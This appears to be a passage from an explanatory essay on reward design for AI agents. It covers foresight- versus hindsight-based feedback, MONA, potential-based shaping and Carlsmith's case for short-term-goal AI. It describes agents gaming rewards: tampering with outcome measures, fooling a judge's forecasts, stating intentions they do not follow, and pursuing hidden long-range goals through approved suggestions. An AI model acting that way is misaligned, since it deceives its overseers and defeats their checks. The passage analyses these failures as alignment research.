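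They conflict over whether feedback should depend on consequences. Farquhar and colleagues cite their experiment with the frozen model as an example of how hindsight can fail. They would rather keep feedback based on foresight and find other ways to make overseers harder to fool. But the outcome reward in their loan task favored using information that the designers wanted the model to ignore, so making credit depend on outcomes taught the model to use it. In the shop, the measure of the outcome was right, because the shopper wanted 8K resolution and the simulation checked for it.

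Whether foresight or hindsight is better seems to depend on which is easier to corrupt, the judge's forecast or the measure of the outcome. Foresight is safer if the agent can tamper with the measure, as in Camera Dropbox, while hindsight is safer if the agent can talk the judge into a false forecast but can't alter the result. Neither method would work against an agent that can do both.

Hindsight also helps less when outcomes are very far off. A simulator can look up whether a television has a certain feature, but it has to predict what a business plan will lead to in ten years. The evaluator is then relying on a forecast again, this time the simulator's, and an agent that can influence that forecast has a way to cheat.

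### Rewarding progress without rewarding circles

Judging each step can also encourage activity for its own sake. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a model that learned to edit videos with software tools. It was rewarded for the final result and, in one version, also for the quality of each turn, as scored by a judge. After 30 updates, the judge's scores kept rising while the reward for results fell. The model kept gathering evidence and often never delivered a video, so 44.1 percent of its runs were cut off, compared with 0.3 percent when only the result was rewarded.

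Reducing the weight of the judge's score to zero between updates 20 and 30 helped. On three types of task, the model then scored 0.568 on average, about the same as the 0.559 from training on results alone. On a fourth type, its score rose by 0.141 over the untrained model's, compared with 0.050. The judge apparently helped early in training but did harm later. MONA could have the same problem if an overseer approves each additional search and never notices that it is time to stop, although this experiment didn't test MONA, since it also rewarded real results.

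For agents that learn from the full return, there is an exact solution to part of this problem. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, assign every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be an estimate of how close the agent is to the goal. When the agent moves from s to s′, it gets an additional reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode of T steps, the discounted additions come to

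(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials in between cancel, as the value estimates do in a sum of TD errors. If the potential is 0 wherever an episode ends, the total is −Φ(s₀). This total depends only on the starting state, so it changes every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best.

An example in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, shows why potential-based shaping can't reward an agent for going in circles. Four positions lie in a row. Each move gives a reward of −1, leaving the last position for the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. To encourage progress, the designers could add 3 for every move forward. Or they could give the positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, so that moving forward adds 3 and moving back subtracts 3.

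| Added reward | One move forward | One move back | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 3 for each move forward | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| Based on potential | +2 | −4 | −2 |

With the simple bonus, the agent gains 1 every time it steps forward and back, so it earns more the longer it puts off reaching the goal. The bicycle agent that rode in circles had the same incentive. With potentials, the agent loses 2 each time it does this, just as it would without any added reward. Ng and colleagues also prove that, for any added reward without this form, there is an environment where it changes which policy is best.

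The most helpful potential is the correct value of each situation under the best policy. The best action then has an average shaped return of 0, and every other action has less, even if the agent looks only one step ahead. MONA's ideal approval ranks actions the same way, because it differs from this shaped return only by Φ(s), which doesn't depend on the action.

Potential-based shaping and MONA behave very differently when the judgment they rely on is wrong. With shaping, an agent that learns from full returns eventually gets back to the policy that earns the most real reward, because a mistaken potential cancels out. For the same reason, a potential can't stop the agent from cheating if cheating earns more. MONA can prevent the cheating because it doesn't use later reward to correct the judgment, so it also can't correct the overseer's mistakes.

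### Rewarding an intention when the agent forms it

A developer who wants an agent to value distant outcomes could avoid the delay in reward by having a judge score what the agent does during training. Suppose a coding agent begins a task by writing that it will keep the program easy to maintain for years. The benefit might not appear until long after training ends, but the judge can read that sentence and reward it immediately.

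The update then makes the *sentence* more likely. Whether anything else changes depends on how the rest of the run affects the reward. Suppose that stating the intention earns 0.5, and following it takes effort that costs 0.2 in the final score:

| Behavior | Total change in reward |
|---|---|
| Doesn't state the intention or follow it | 0 |
| States the intention and follows it | +0.3 |
| States the intention and ignores it | +0.5 |

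Training on the full return favors the third behavior. Optimizing each step separately wouldn't help by itself, because the statement would still be rewarded with 0.5, and the later steps would still get more reward without the effort.

Such a reward can still be useful. A model trained on human text may tend to do what it has said it will do. Strengthening the statement could then also strengthen the behavior, at least while following through has little downside. One way to check is to replace the stated intention with a different one partway through a run and see whether the agent's later actions change. If they don't, the statement probably isn't guiding them.

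The developer could also have the judge reward later steps that serve the intention. In the example, the second behavior would become the best if the reward for following the intention were more than 0.2. But the reward for the statement would then matter much less, since the agent would learn directly from approval of its actions.

Making the reward potential-based removes the incentive to state intentions the agent won't carry out. The agent would get 0.5 when it formed the intention and lose 0.5 when it dropped it or the task ended. If the agent learns from the full return, these amounts cancel, and the intention survives training only if it helps with the real reward. This can help the agent discover useful plans sooner, but it can't make the best policy take account of anything after the episode if it didn't already. An undiscounted return like ProCredit's has a similar limit, since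 it credits an early intention only with progress that appears before the run ends. If the algorithm optimizes each step alone, the later loss doesn't count against stating the intention, so training again reinforces empty promises.

A reward for long-range concern therefore only speeds up learning unless it changes which behavior earns the most reward. If it does, what the agent learns depends on how well the judge can tell a real commitment from a convincing statement.

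### How much work needs long-term goals?

For many purposes, developers may not need to instill long-term goals. Carlsmith argues that AI systems with only short-term goals could do much of the research that would make AI safer. They could write papers that people and other systems evaluate soon afterward, run short experiments, look for bugs in code, or test a system's security. These tasks don't seem to require an AI that cares about what happens in a year.

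He also argues that such a system can help with long-term projects. Suppose someone wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. The AI optimizes only the reward it gets for each plan or next step it suggests. If the person can recognize good suggestions, even if they couldn't come up with them, the AI earns the most reward by suggesting steps that lead to the billion. It looks a year ahead only because the person's immediate judgment rewards it for doing so.

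This divides the work much as MONA does, and it depends on the same assumption, that checking a step is easier than finding it. Carlsmith adds that if the person is easy to fool, the likely result is plans that look good but fail, which is less dangerous than an AI that uses its plans to gain power. That is plausible if the AI cares only about its immediate reward. But MONA and similar training only remove the incentive for longer plans. A model that already had goals beyond the episode could keep them and choose, from the suggestions the person would approve, the ones that serve those goals.

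Carlsmith lists other reasons for doubt. Some important tasks may be too hard for people even to check. Developers may not have enough control over a system's goals to keep them short-term. Someone could turn a capable short-term system into a long-term one fairly easily. Companies may also find that training directly for long-term results works better.

Developers also want AI systems to avoid some harms that are far in the future. If a user asks for help with a bomb that won't go off for a decade, the model should refuse, even though its training covers only short conversations. A judge can reward that refusal immediately because the danger is easy to foresee. For less obvious harms, Carlsmith suggests that people could rely on their own reasoning about where a system's proposals will lead, so that the system doesn't need long-term goals. But he thinks people might train AI systems to pursue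 such goals anyway, because they want long-term results, such as making a company as profitable as possible a year from now.
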